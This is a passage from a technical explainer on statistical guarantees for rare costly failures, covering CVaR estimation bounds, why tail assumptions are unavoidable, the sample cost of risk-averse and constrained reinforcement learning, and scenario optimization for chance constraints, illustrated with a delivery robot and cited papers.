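Many costs, such as compensation payments and repair bills, have no obvious maximum B, so researchers instead make assumptions about how quickly costs become less likely as they get larger.

The strictest common assumption is that the costs are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tail shrinks at least as fast as that of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. Sub-exponential costs may have a heavier tail, but it must still shrink exponentially. Kolla and colleagues state a guarantee for each class, but neither helps an operator who wants an upper limit on CVaR, because both guarantees limit the chance that the estimate is too high, when the danger is that it is too low.

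Their conditions are also impossible to satisfy. For sub-Gaussian costs, they require VaR to be more than σ√(2 ln(1/τ)) above the mean, which is 2.45σ at τ = 5%. But a sub-Gaussian tail always has less than 5% of episodes beyond that point, so VaR cannot be that high. For a normal distribution, VaR is 1.64σ above the mean. The condition for sub-exponential costs fails for the same reason.

Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, cover errors in both directions, for continuous costs. For sub-exponential costs, which they call light-tailed, the chance of an error larger than t is at most

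6 exp( −c n τ² t² / (2(σ² + VaR²)) )

when t is not too large. The number of episodes therefore grows as 1/(τ²t²), which is the slower 1/τ rate again. The constant c depends on the distribution itself, in particular on how densely the costs are packed around VaR, so a tester who does not know the distribution cannot turn the formula into a number of episodes.

For heavy-tailed costs, Prashanth and colleagues assume only that the average of |C|^p is below a known number u, for some power p above 1 and at most 2. With p = 2 this is a limit on the average squared cost. A single enormous cost could ruin an ordinary average, so their estimator discards the i-th episode if its cost is above

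(u i / ln(1/δ))^(1/p)

The threshold rises as the test goes on. Under the assumption about u, the discarded costs add little to the true average, so leaving them out causes only a small error.

For the robot with p = 2, u = 100 and δ = 0.05, the threshold starts at about 6 and reaches 100 at the 300th delivery. If the robot causes an injury costing 100 in the first 299 deliveries, the estimator discards that delivery. The assumption that the average squared cost is below 100 justifies this, but it is a strong assumption. It implies that such injuries happen in less than 1% of deliveries. It also implies, before the robot has made any deliveries, that CVaR at τ = 1% is below 100, because CVaR can never exceed (u/τ)^(1/p).

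The number of episodes in this guarantee grows as 1/(τt) to the power p/(p − 1), so it depends heavily on p.

| Assumed power p | Episodes needed to halve the error | Episodes needed for a τ ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times as many | 100 billion times as many |

Some of the reported differences between tail classes come from the proofs, not the costs themselves. Pandey, Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures*, cite earlier guarantees under which halving a small error takes 16 times as many episodes for sub-Gaussian costs and 64 times as many for sub-exponential ones. For normal and exponential distributions, they reduce both factors to about 4. Their estimator discards extreme values. For a normal distribution centred on 0, it ignores costs above σ√(2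 ln n), or 4.3σ when n is 10,000, so the tester has to know σ.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Estimating VaR requires none of these tail assumptions, as Kolla and colleagues point out. A tester can put an upper limit on it by counting. In 10,000 deliveries, about 100 should cost more than the true VaR at τ = 1%, and the chance that fewer than 84 do is below 5%. The 84th highest cost is therefore a 95% upper confidence limit on VaR, no matter how large the 83 costs above it are.

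In *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956), Bahadur and Savage proved that no useful confidence interval for the mean exists if the distribution is known only to have a finite mean. Their argument applies to CVaR with almost no changes.

Suppose someone proposes a method that turns the costs of 10,000 deliveries into a 95% upper limit on CVaR at τ = 1%, valid for every possible distribution. Apply it to an ordinary robot. Then imagine a second robot that behaves identically except that one delivery in ten million ends in a catastrophe costing a billion. These catastrophes alone raise the second robot's CVaR to at least

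(1/10,000,000) × 1,000,000,000 / 0.01 = 10,000

The method has to give the second robot a limit of at least 10,000 in 95% of tests. But 99.9% of the second robot's tests contain no catastrophe, and these look exactly like tests of the first robot. The method must therefore give the first robot a limit of at least 10,000 in about 94.9% of its tests, even if that robot has never done anything worse than bump into a wall.

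The figure of 10,000 is arbitrary. Making the catastrophe more severe can raise the limit above any finite value, and making it rarer can bring the 94.9% arbitrarily close to 95%. A method that is valid for every distribution must therefore give an infinite limit at least 95% of the time. A larger test does not help, because for any n there is a catastrophe rare enough to stay out of the sample.

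Assuming that the costs have a finite variance, or even that they are sub-Gaussian, does not help either, because the second robot's costs never exceed a billion and so satisfy both assumptions. The operator has to assume a specific number, such as a value for B, σ or u, that rules the second robot out. The operator can also rule it out by fitting a model of the tail, which means assuming a shape for the costs beyond those observed.

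The impossibility applies only to upper limits. If costs cannot be negative, the method of Thomas and Learned-Miller also gives a lower limit on CVaR, with no assumption about the maximum cost. A test therefore requires such an assumption to show that a robot is safe enough, but not to show that it is too dangerous.

### When the assumed maximum sets the answer

Suppose 10,000 deliveries end without an injury and the worst hundred are all hard bumps, each with a cost of 10. The estimated CVaR at τ = 1% is then 10. The upper limit on the true CVaR depends on the highest cost the operator believes a delivery could have.

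The rule of three gives a simple upper limit on CVaR for a record like this. With 95% confidence, at most 3 in 10,000 deliveries cost more than 10, the highest cost observed. Those deliveries could make up 3% of the tail. In the worst case, each of them costs B and every other delivery in the tail costs 10, so the limit is 0.03 × B + 0.97 × 10. The table compares this limit with two of the general formulas.

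| Assumed maximum B | Rule of three | Wang and colleagues | Thomas and Learned-Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7 | 98.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 896 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 310 | 8,870 | 10,000 |

The data are the same in every row. If the operator requires a CVaR of at most 20, the robot passes by the rule of three when B is 100 and fails when B is 1,000. More deliveries would reduce the weight on B, but it took 10,000 clean deliveries to get it down to 3%. At τ = 0.1%, the same deliveries would give a weight of 30%.

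Testing can show that B is too low, if some delivery has a cost above B, but it cannot show that B is high enough. Support for B has to come from elsewhere, such as the robot's weight and top speed, which limit how hard it can hit someone. Those limits don't cover the case where the robot stops on a crossing and a bus swerves to avoid it.

Researchers in reinforcement learning often scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, as Wang and colleagues do. An operator can do something similar by recording any cost above 100 as 100. The maximum is then correct by definition, and the guarantee is valid for the recorded cost. But in the CVaR that the operator certifies, a delivery that injures nine people now counts the same as one that injures one.

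## How much more data does it take to learn a tail-safe policy than to check one?

The counts so far apply to one finished policy. A training program must search many policies for a good one, and it needs enough data to support every comparison it makes.

### Why the best-looking policy is usually worse than it looks

Suppose an operator has 20 equally dangerous candidate policies. Like the robot in the previous section, each injures someone in one delivery out of 2,000 and has a true CVaR of 55 at τ = 0.1%. The operator tests each policy in 10,000 deliveries and keeps the one with the lowest estimated CVaR. A single test has only a 4% chance of containing fewer than two injuries, but the chance that at least one of the 20 tests does is 56%. When that happens, the chosen policy has an estimated CVaR of 19 or less, even though its true CVaR is 55.

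The same thing happens when the operator counts violations. A clean record of 2,995 deliveries certifies a violation probability of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. If 1,000 candidates all have violation probabilities slightly above 0.001, about 50 will pass. To keep the chance of any false certificate at 5%, the operator can divide δ by 1,000, which requires about 9,900 clean deliveries per candidate, or 3.3 times as many. Each candidate needs its own deliveries, so the total is about 9.9 million.

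An operator can avoid this correction by choosing a policy on one set of data and testing it on fresh deliveries. The test then takes the usual 2,995 deliveries, no matter how the operator found the policy. But the test doesn't help find a policy that will pass, and an operator who keeps submitting new policies until one passes needs the correction again.

Training is also difficult because every update changes the distribution of costs. If the robot learns to avoid crowded pavements by driving along the road, its worst episodes will involve cars, and its earlier deliveries will contain little information about such episodes.

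Learning is feasible because the same data can be used to evaluate many policies. Suppose the robot can be in S = 1,000 different situations and has A = 4 actions in each. There are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to every situation, far too many to test. But a program can record what tends to follow each action in each situation, so one delivery provides evidence about every policy that would have taken the same action in the same situation. The amount of data required by the guarantees below therefore grows with S × A, which is 4,000 here, rather than with the number of policies. The guarantees assume that the program can list the situations and visit them repeatedly, which a robot that sees the street through a camera can't do directly.

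### Learning to reduce the CVaR of a whole episode

Wang and colleagues evaluate learning by regret. For each training episode, they subtract the CVaR of the best policy from the CVaR of the policy in use. Regret is the sum of these differences over all K episodes.

Wang and colleagues start with a bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of A options and sees the result. An operator who deploys one of 20 finished policies each morning faces a bandit with A = 20. They prove that for every algorithm there is some bandit on which its regret is at least about √(AK/τ), and they give an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. At each turn, the algorithm picks the option whose CVaR could still plausibly be the lowest. It therefore keeps trying dangerous options until it has enough data to rule them out, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

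In full reinforcement learning, the lower bound on regret becomes √(SAK/τ). The paper's algorithm for this case has a regret of about √(SAK)/τ in general, and √(SAK/τ) under an additional assumption about costs. Setting regret/K equal to ε and solving for K gives the number of episodes after which the average gap to the best policy is ε. The table scales costs to between 0 and 1 and omits constants and logarithms.

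| Task | Episodes that suffice | With τ = 1% and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Check one policy | 1/(τε²) | 10,000 |
| Choose among 20 policies | A/(τε²) | 200,000 |
| Learn a policy, with the assumption | SA/(τε²) | 40 million |
| Learn a policy, without it | SA/(τ²ε²) | 4 billion |

The real counts are larger. With their constants included, the formulas in the previous section required about 200,000 episodes for the first row. The ratios between the rows are more informative, and they show that learning takes 4,000 to 400,000 times as many episodes as checking.

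The additional assumption concerns VaR. A program that minimizes CVaR picks a threshold u and tries to reduce the average amount by which an episode's total cost exceeds u. The best action depends on how close the robot's total already is to u, because a light bump adds nothing to the excess while the total stays below u and counts in full after that. The right u is the VaR of the policy being learned. If u is close to that VaR, the excess is 0 in nearly all episodes and varies little, which produced the 1/√τ rate for checking. The argument for that rate fails if u is far from the VaR.

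Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the total cost of every policy has a continuous distribution whose density never falls below some fixed minimum. This makes it possible to estimate VaR reliably from data, which may be impossible otherwise. Suppose exactly 1% of deliveries end in an injury costing 100, and all others cost 10 or less. About half of all samples will then contain slightly more than 1% injuries, so the estimated VaR at τ = 1% will be 100 in some samples and 10 or less in others, however large the samples are.

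The delivery robot's costs do not meet this assumption. Adding a tiny random amount to each cost was enough to satisfy the condition in Brown's theorem, but it does not help here because there would still be no deliveries with a cost of, say, 50. Wang and colleagues proved that the assumption is unnecessary for bandits and left open whether it is necessary for reinforcement learning.

The lower bound may also overstate how much data many real tasks need. Its proof uses an artificial problem in which every sequence of actions leads to a separate outcome, so data from one sequence gives no information about another. Pedestrian crossings resemble one another, and a program that exploits the resemblance could need fewer episodes, though the proof doesn't establish how many fewer.

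### Applying CVaR at every step

A policy can have a low CVaR of total cost despite a dangerous moment if the rest of the episode makes up for it. Iterated CVaR, a more cautious objective, applies the measure at every step. The calculation works backwards from the end of the episode. For each state, it averages the values of the worst fraction τ of possible next states and adds the cost of the current step.

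Suppose a delivery crosses ten roads, and each road has an independent 10% chance of a delay, which carries a 1-point penalty. At τ = 10%, the CVaR of the total penalty is about 2.8. Iterated CVaR uses only the worst tenth of outcomes at every crossing, so it equals 10, the penalty for a delivery delayed on all ten roads, which happens once in ten billion deliveries.

Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, ask how much data this objective requires when the learner has a simulator that can start from any situation and try any action. They count single simulated steps, not episodes. Future rewards are discounted, and H below stands for the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. Again without constants and logarithms, their results for small τ are:

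- SAH⁴/(τ²ε²) steps are enough to find a policy within ε of the best.
- In the worst case, no algorithm can manage with fewer than about SAH⁴/(τε²).

Learning to optimize the ordinary average takes SAH³/ε² steps. With H = 100 and τ = 1%, iterated CVaR therefore takes between 10,000 and a million times as many. The two limits differ by a factor of 1/τ, so the gap between them grows as the events get rarer.

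The simulator makes a large difference. Deng and colleagues list an earlier lower limit, by Du and colleagues (2022), for a learner that has to begin every episode at the start. It grows as 1/τ^(H−1), which is a factor of a billion when τ = 10% and there are ten steps. It grows this fast because iterated CVaR can give full weight to a situation at the end of a chain of unlikely events. A robot that sets out from the depot each time almost never reaches that situation, while a simulator can place it there directly, provided someone knows the situation exists.

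### When every rare transition has to appear in the data

All these formulas go to infinity as τ approaches 0, but the amount of data needed for learning does not always. Let p_min be the smallest nonzero probability that any action leads to any next situation. If τ is at most p_min, the worst fraction τ of next situations is the single worst possible one, so the program only has to find which outcomes are possible, without estimating how likely each one is.

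Deng and colleagues show that the number of simulated steps is then about

SA / p_min

up to logarithms, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The required accuracy ε and the horizon H both drop out. There is no contradiction with the earlier lower limit, whose proof uses transitions rarer than τ, which the condition on p_min excludes.

This is the failure-free testing problem, repeated for every situation and action. The program assigns zero probability to any transition missing from its data, so it may choose actions that lead straight to one. The data don't show which missing transition would be the worst, so the program has to try each action until every possible outcome has very probably appeared.

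If p_min is one in a million and there are 4,000 situation-action pairs, seeing the worst outcome of every pair with 95% confidence takes about 11.3 million tries per pair, or 45 billion in total. The operator also has to supply p_min. If its true value is one in a billion, the program will most likely finish its 45 billion steps without seeing some of the worst outcomes, and nothing in the data will show that they are missing.

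### Allowing small violations, or none

Methods that constrain the average cumulative cost instead of CVaR usually treat the task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the learner maximizes average reward while keeping that cost at or below a limit b. Because a learner with finite data cannot know the average cost exactly, the task has two versions: relaxed feasibility, which lets the final policy's average cost exceed b by up to ε, and strict feasibility, which allows no excess. In both, the policy's reward must be within ε of the best that the constraint allows, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ.

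Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm for learners without a simulator. For episodes of H steps, where each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, the number of episodes it needs is about

SAH³/ε² under relaxed feasibility, and

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility.

The relaxed count is the same as for learning with no constraint. The strict count is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², where the Slater constant ζ is how far below the limit the safest available policy can stay. With H = 100, that factor is 10,000 for ζ = 1 and a million for ζ = 0.1.

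The factor comes from the safety margin. To avoid exceeding the true limit, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues trains against a slightly lower one, which reduces the reward. They show that the margin can be at most ζε/(2H) if the lost reward is to stay within ε. The algorithm must therefore estimate the average cost to within about ζε/H instead of ε. This tolerance is smaller by a factor of H/ζ, and the number of samples grows with the square of that factor.

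*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) had already proved that a dependence on ζ is unavoidable, and it explains why with a two-option example. In a version adapted to the robot, a fast route earns 100 points and has an average cost 1 above the limit, while a slow route earns nothing and has an average cost 1 below it. Here ζ is 1. The best permitted policy picks each route half the time and earns 50 points on average.

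Suppose the operator overestimates the cost of the slow route by 0.1. To be sure of meeting the limit, the robot must take the slow route about 52.6% of the time, and its reward falls to 47.4. If the two routes were only 0.1 above and 0.1 below the limit, the same error would make the slow route appear to sit exactly at the limit. The robot could then never take the fast route, and its reward would fall from 50 to 0. When the safest policy is only slightly below the limit, a small error in estimated cost can greatly reduce how often the robot is allowed to take the fast route. Under relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.1, the robot could ignore an error of this size.

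The lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues applies to learners with a simulator. Liu and colleagues point out that it also applies to learners without one, since a simulator can be used to generate ordinary episodes. By their conversion, the bound matches the amount of data their own algorithm needs, so a better algorithm could not remove the factor of H²/ζ² in the worst case.

The same gap appears when the task has no end and the objective is the long-run average. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find that strict feasibility requires an extra factor of 1/ζ² in the number of samples and prove that this dependence is necessary. Additional constraints may widen the gap. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025),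 the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of constraints d under relaxed feasibility and to d³ under strict feasibility. These are upper bounds, so some of that growth may come from the method.

"Zero violation" in this literature means only that the *average* cost stays within the limit, so a policy can meet this strict standard and still injure people. The relaxed standard lets the average exceed the limit by ε. If an injury counts as 1, the maximum cost of a single step, then ε = 0.01 permits one additional injury in every 100 deliveries.

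An operator can turn the average constraint into a chance constraint by setting the cost to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then p, and the limit b is p0. ζ is at most b, because no policy has a cost below 0. For p0 = 10⁻⁶ and H = 100, the factor H²/ζ² is therefore at least 10¹⁶. This is probably far too pessimistic, since the formula also covers costs that vary much more than a one-in-a-million event does. Still, a general guarantee for average costs is of little use to an operator concerned only with a very rare injury.

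### Episodes that a CVaR policy gradient throws away

Large-scale training rarely uses algorithms that list every situation. It more often uses a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy after each batch of episodes. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes the CVaR version, which learns only from the worst episodes in the batch. Tamar and colleagues introduced this version in 2015.

At τ = 1%, only ten deliveries in a batch of 1,000 affect the update. To learn from 1,000 deliveries per update, the program would have to run 100,000, then another 100,000 for the next update because the policy has changed.

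The discarded episodes can also be the ones that show how to improve. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success". Suppose 95% of deliveries end with a hard bump at a narrow gate, at a cost of 10, and in the other 5% the robot happens to take a side path and touches nothing. At τ = 10%, a batch of 200 deliveries has a tail of 20, all with a cost of 10. The update weights each tail episode by how much its cost differs from VaR, which is also 10, so every weight is 0 and the policy does not change. The side path would affect the update only if the robot already took it in more than 180 of the 200 deliveries.

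Their remedy, an algorithm called CeSoR, starts training with a large τ, so that the policy can learn from successful episodes early on, and gradually lowers τ to its target. It also runs more episodes under the conditions that produced the worst results, and reweights the episodes to correct for the oversampling. Greenberg and colleagues report better tail results than the standard CVaR gradient in maze navigation, simulated driving and server allocation, including cases where the standard method failed completely.

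If the streets are icy in 2% of deliveries and nearly all of the worst 1% happen on ice, a simulator that makes half of its deliveries icy produces about 25 times as many useful episodes. A batch of 1,000 then contains around 250 instead of ten. The gain depends on the operator having included ice in the conditions the program can vary. It also depends on some early icy deliveries going badly, because the program identifies dangerous conditions from the worst episodes it has already run.

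## How many sampled scenarios make an optimized decision satisfy a chance constraint?

Learning a policy takes so much data partly because every change to the policy changes what the robot encounters, but some decisions don't have this problem. Suppose the operator wants to set a speed limit for the robot on each of ten streets. On every delivery, sensors record how slippery each street was and how far ahead the robot could have seen a pedestrian there. These conditions do not depend on the robot's speed, so the operator can replay a recorded delivery with any set of ten limits and check whether the robot could have stopped in time. Each replayed delivery is a scenario. The limits violate the constraint in a scenario if, on at least one street, the robot could not have stopped in time.

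The operator wants the highest total speed that keeps the violation probability p at or below p0, which is a chance-constrained optimization problem.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Finding the best limits can be hard even for an operator who knows the probability of every road condition. Geng and Xie explain that the set of acceptable decisions is usually not convex, even when the constraint in each scenario is. A set is convex if every weighted average of two members also belongs to it. The safe speeds in a single scenario form a convex set because the stopping distance at the average of two speeds is never more than the average of their stopping distances.

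The chance constraint doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose each of two streets ices over in one delivery out of 1,000, the two never ice over in the same delivery, and p0 is 0.001. The operator can allow a high speed on the first street and a low speed on the second, or the reverse. Either plan violates the constraint in one delivery out of 1,000. The average of the two plans sets a medium speed on both streets. If that is still too fast for ice, p rises to 0.002, above p0.

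The operator therefore has to choose where to accept the risk, and with 40 streets there are about a trillion combinations. Geng and Xie cite proofs that chance-constrained optimization is NP-hard and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The one easy case they identify is a single linear constraint with normally distributed uncertainty.

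### Enforcing the constraint in every scenario

In 2005 Calafiore and Campi analysed an approximate method that avoids this choice. The operator draws n independent scenarios, requires the speeds to be safe in every one, and finds the fastest speeds that qualify. Decisions that satisfy several convex constraints form a convex set, so a standard solver can handle the problem. The operator needs samples of the road conditions but does not need to know their distribution.

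A support constraint is a sampled scenario whose removal would improve the solution. In the street example, the most restrictive scenario for each street sets the limit there. With ten streets, there are therefore at most ten support constraints, and removing any other scenario does not change the solution.

Similarly, every convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints. With two variables, the solution is a point pushed as far as possible in one direction inside a convex region. It stops against one boundary or in a corner where two meet. If a third boundary passes through the same corner, two of the three are enough to hold the point there, and the other can be removed without moving it. The general proof uses Helly's theorem, which gives a condition for convex sets to share a point.

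Optimization can therefore fit the decision to only d of the scenarios, and the rest act much like a test on fresh data. Campi and Garatti turned this into an exact result in 2008. For a convex problem with a unique solution, the probability that the solution's violation probability exceeds p0 is at most

sum from i = 0 to d − 1 of (n choose i) × p0^i × (1 − p0)^(n − i)

where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i scenarios out of n. The operator makes n large enough for this sum to be at most δ. No better formula exists that uses only n, d and p0. As Calafiore (2016) explains in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, the bound is an equality for problems that always have exactly d support constraints.

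The sum is also the chance of seeing fewer than d violations in n trials when the violation probability is p0. This is the Clopper-Pearson calculation for a test with d − 1 failures. Optimizing d variables on n scenarios gives the same upper limit on p as testing one fixed decision n times and observing d − 1 failures. With d = 1, the sum is (1 − p0)^n, as for a test with no failures.

### From ten variables to a million

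A simpler condition is sufficient:

n ≥ (2/p0) × (ln(1/δ) + d)

The table gives the number of scenarios for p0 = 0.001 and δ = one in a million.

| Decision variables, d | Binomial sum | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,800 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 32,700 | 48,000 |
| 100 | 155,000 | 228,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.005 billion | 2 billion |

Checking ten speed limits the operator had already fixed would take about 13,800 trials without a violation. Choosing the ten limits and certifying them with the same data takes about 48,000 scenarios by the simple formula, or 32,700 if a computer solves the binomial sum for n directly. Both figures are two to four times the number needed for a check, whereas the learning guarantees in the previous section required thousands of times as many episodes as a check.

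High confidence requires relatively few extra scenarios. Lowering δ from one in a million to one in a trillion adds only 27,600 to the number given by the simple formula, and Calafiore reports that users commonly choose values that low. *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to compute certificates that a system will stay in a safe region for a set time. Earlier data-driven methods for the same task needed data in proportion to 1/δ, which is a billion when δ is one in a billion, while ln(1/δ) is about 21.

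The dependence on d is a bigger obstacle. A neural network policy has one decision variable for each adjustable number in the network, and a million is small by current standards. The simple formula then requires two billion scenarios, which a fleet making a million deliveries a day would take more than five years to collect. Even with that many scenarios, the guarantee would not hold, because it requires a convex problem and training a neural network is not one. Testing the finished network still takes only 13,800 fresh deliveries without a violation, whatever the network's size.

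Without convexity, as Geng and Xie note, the number of support constraints can exceed d. Guarantees for nonconvex problems instead count how many scenarios are needed to reproduce the decision. Suppose that solving the problem with only k of the n scenarios gives the same decision as solving it with all of them. The other n − k scenarios then serve as a test that the decision has passed. For any particular set of k scenarios, a decision with p above p0 passes the rest with probability at most (1 − p0)^(n−k). The operator does not know in advance which k scenarios will matter, so the total error probability is at most

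(n choose k) × (1 − p0)^(n−k)

For k = 10, with p0 and δ as before, this approach requires about 115,000 scenarios. If the operator learns k only by solving the problem, dividing δ among the possible values of k raises the count to about 128,000 when k turns out to be 10. That is four times the convex count, but the approach requires no assumption about the shape of the constraints or the number of variables. It rarely helps with neural networks, because ordinary training uses every episode and no small subset would reproduce the same network.

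### The cost of too many scenarios

Each new scenario can lower the robot's speed limits but never raise them. As n grows, the limits approach those for the worst possible road conditions and p falls towards 0, so the robot is safe but slow. For a problem with exactly d support constraints, the average violation probability of the solution is d/(n + 1). With ten streets and 48,000 scenarios, that is 0.0002, a fifth of the operator's tolerance.

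The waste is greater when few of the variables matter. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (Picallo and Dörfler, 2019) gives an example in which a decision with 30 variables must go as far as possible in one direction while staying inside a ball of random radius. Only the smallest sampled radius restricts the decision, so there is always one support constraint, but the theorem allows for 30. The radius is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the allowed violation probability p0 is 5%, so the best permitted decision lies 0.05 from the centre. With 923 scenarios, the solutions lay on average only 0.001 from the centre.

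An operator who knows in advance that a constraint restricts only some directions can replace d with a smaller number, which Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2017) call the support rank in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*. For example, when decisions span many time steps, a limit on today's stock level cannot depend on tomorrow's orders. In the ball example, knowing that only one scenario can matter reduces the number of scenarios required to 135 at the same δ of 0.1%, and the average solution would then lie about 0.007 from the centre.

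Another remedy is to discard the most restrictive scenarios after seeing them. Discarding R scenarios changes the bound to

(R + d − 1 choose R) × sum from i = 0 to R + d − 1 of (n choose i) × p0^i × (1 − p0)^(n − i)

provided that the final solution violates every discarded scenario. The factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose which scenarios to drop. To discard five, Picallo and Dörfler raised n from 923 to 1,535, and the average solution moved out from 0.001 to 0.004. Both counts are slightly too small for their stated δ, since the formulas give 986 and about 1,590, but this barely affects the comparison. Schildbach and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the solution converges to the true optimum as the operator discards more scenarios, at the price of more data and computation.

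### Counting support constraints afterwards

Often the operator cannot tell in advance how many scenarios will matter. If ice usually covers the whole town at once, a single icy delivery may set the limits on all ten streets. Campi and Garatti's "wait and judge" method lets the operator solve the problem first, count the support constraints s, and then calculate the upper limit on p. The limit is the value q between 0 and 1 that solves

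(δ/(n + 1)) × sum from m = s to n of (m choose s) × (1 − q)^(m − s) = (n choose s) × (1 − q)^(n − s)

With 32,700 scenarios and δ = one in a million, the limit on the violation probability is about 0.0006 for one support constraint, 0.0009 for five, and 0.0012 for ten. The original theorem guarantees 0.001 for any convex problem with ten variables, so an operator who waits to count the support constraints and finds all ten gets a slightly worse limit. Picallo and Dörfler combined this method with discarding. In the ball example, they could drop five scenarios without the large increase in n, and the average violation probability of the solutions reached 0.007.

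If the limit is too high, Geng and Xie suggest adding scenarios and solving again. But the theorem assumes a fixed n, so an operator who checks the limit several times has to divide δ among the checks, as does a tester who keeps extending a failure-free test.

Calafiore proposes a different use of repetition for cases where the solver cannot handle tens of thousands of constraints. The operator solves a smaller problem that has, say, a 60% chance of giving an acceptable decision, tests the decision, and starts again with new scenarios if it fails. For ten variables and p0 = 0.001, about 10,500 scenarios are enough for a 60% chance. With an exact test, the operator needs at most 1.67 rounds on average, and the chance of needing more than 23 is below one in a billion. Using far fewer scenarios would take too many rounds. With 3,000 scenarios, a problem with ten support constraints would need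 about 900 on average.

An exact test is usually impossible, so Calafiore also analyses a version that counts violations in a separate sample. That sample has to be large because the average violation probability after optimizing with 10,500 scenarios is about 0.00095, and many candidate decisions will be too close to 0.001 to classify reliably with a small sample. The method mainly shifts computation from optimization to testing, which is worthwhile when checking a decision against a scenario takes much less computation than adding that scenario to the optimization problem.

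### Allowing violations in the sample

Sample average approximation, which Luedtke and Ahmed analysed in 2008, allows the decision to violate up to a set share of the sampled scenarios. The solver chooses the ones whose violation improves the objective most, a choice that Calafiore and Campi's method avoids. The solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each scenario, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. If the decision may violate 24 of 48,000 scenarios, there are more than 10⁸⁸ ways to choose them. Good solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the worst case remains intractable.

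In return, the solution can be much less conservative, because the operator can set the permitted share close to p0. The share must stay somewhat below p0 because a decision optimized on a sample tends to violate the constraint more often outside it.

Geng and Xie give a version of Luedtke and Ahmed's guarantee that does not require convexity. It assumes that the decision variables have a bounded range of width D, that a small change in the decision changes the constraint value by at most L times as much, and that the solution satisfies the constraint with a margin γ in all but the permitted share of scenarios. The number of scenarios required grows with d × ln(2LD/γ) and with the inverse square of the gap between the permitted share and p0, so it becomes very large when violations must be rare. With ten variables, a permitted share of half of p0, 2LD/γ = 100, and the same p0 and δ as before,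 the guarantee requires about 545 million scenarios.

### When the worst scenarios are very large

Conservatism moves the decision much further from the optimum when the uncertain quantities have heavy tails. Suppose an insurer wants a reserve that covers its loss with probability 99.9%, and sets it equal to the largest loss in 13,800 sampled scenarios. If losses follow a normal distribution centred on 0, the correct reserve is 3.09 standard deviations and the largest sampled loss is typically about 3.9, which is 26% too much. If the loss exceeds x with probability 1/x, the correct reserve is 1,000 and the largest sampled loss is typically about 20,000.

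Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, reduce the number of constraints in such problems by leaving out scenarios that cannot affect the solution. In one example, 15 insurance firms owe money to one another, and each firm's loss has the 1/x tail. A planner wants the smallest rescue fund that keeps every firm solvent with probability 99.9%.

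Any acceptable fund must let each firm survive all but the worst 0.1% of its own losses, so the planner can restrict the search to funds that do this. Under such a fund, a firm can go bankrupt only in scenarios where at least one firm has a loss in its own worst 0.1%. These make up no more than 1.5% of all scenarios, and the program keeps only these. Among them, the tolerated violation probability is at least 0.1/1.5, or one in 15, instead of one in 1,000.

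With δ = one in 100,000, Blanchet and colleagues report about 2,000 sampled constraints for their method and more than 200,000 for the ordinary method. Both counts use Calafiore and Campi's 2006 bound, which multiplies d by a factor of ln(2/p0). The simple formula based on the 2008 theorem would lower the counts to about 800 and 53,000. Their method would then reduce the number of samples about 67-fold, compared with a hundredfold or more in the published counts.

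The reduction makes the problem easier to solve but does not necessarily reduce the data needed. If the program draws ordinary scenarios and rejects those without an extreme loss, it keeps about one in 67, so 800 constraints still require about 53,000 draws. To use fewer draws, the planner must sample the extreme losses directly, which is possible in this example because the planner knows their distribution. A planner with only a record of past losses would first have to estimate where each firm's worst 0.1% begins.

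Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of power-law tails, the number of constraints stays bounded as p0 shrinks. They also prove that the solution's objective value stays within a constant factor of the optimum with high probability, but not that the factor is small. In 1,000 repetitions, their method and the ordinary one always met the chance constraint, and theirs produced smaller rescue funds. Some of that advantage is probably because the older bound makes the ordinary method enforce more scenarios than it needs.

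### A controller that uses far fewer scenarios

Engineers sometimes use the scenario method with far fewer scenarios than the theorem requires. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) add the method to a controller that predicts a machine's behaviour from past recordings instead of a physical model. Each scenario is a sequence of past prediction errors. At every step the controller plans a series of actions, and the predicted outputs must stay within their limits when any of these sequences is added to them.

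The controller was tested in simulation on a Boeing 747 and on a pair of connected water tanks. For a violation probability of 10% and δ of one in a million, the simple formula gave 19,497 scenarios for the aircraft problem, which has 961 decision variables, and 3,797 for the tank problem, which has 176. The controllers used only 50 scenarios for the aircraft and 20 for the tanks.

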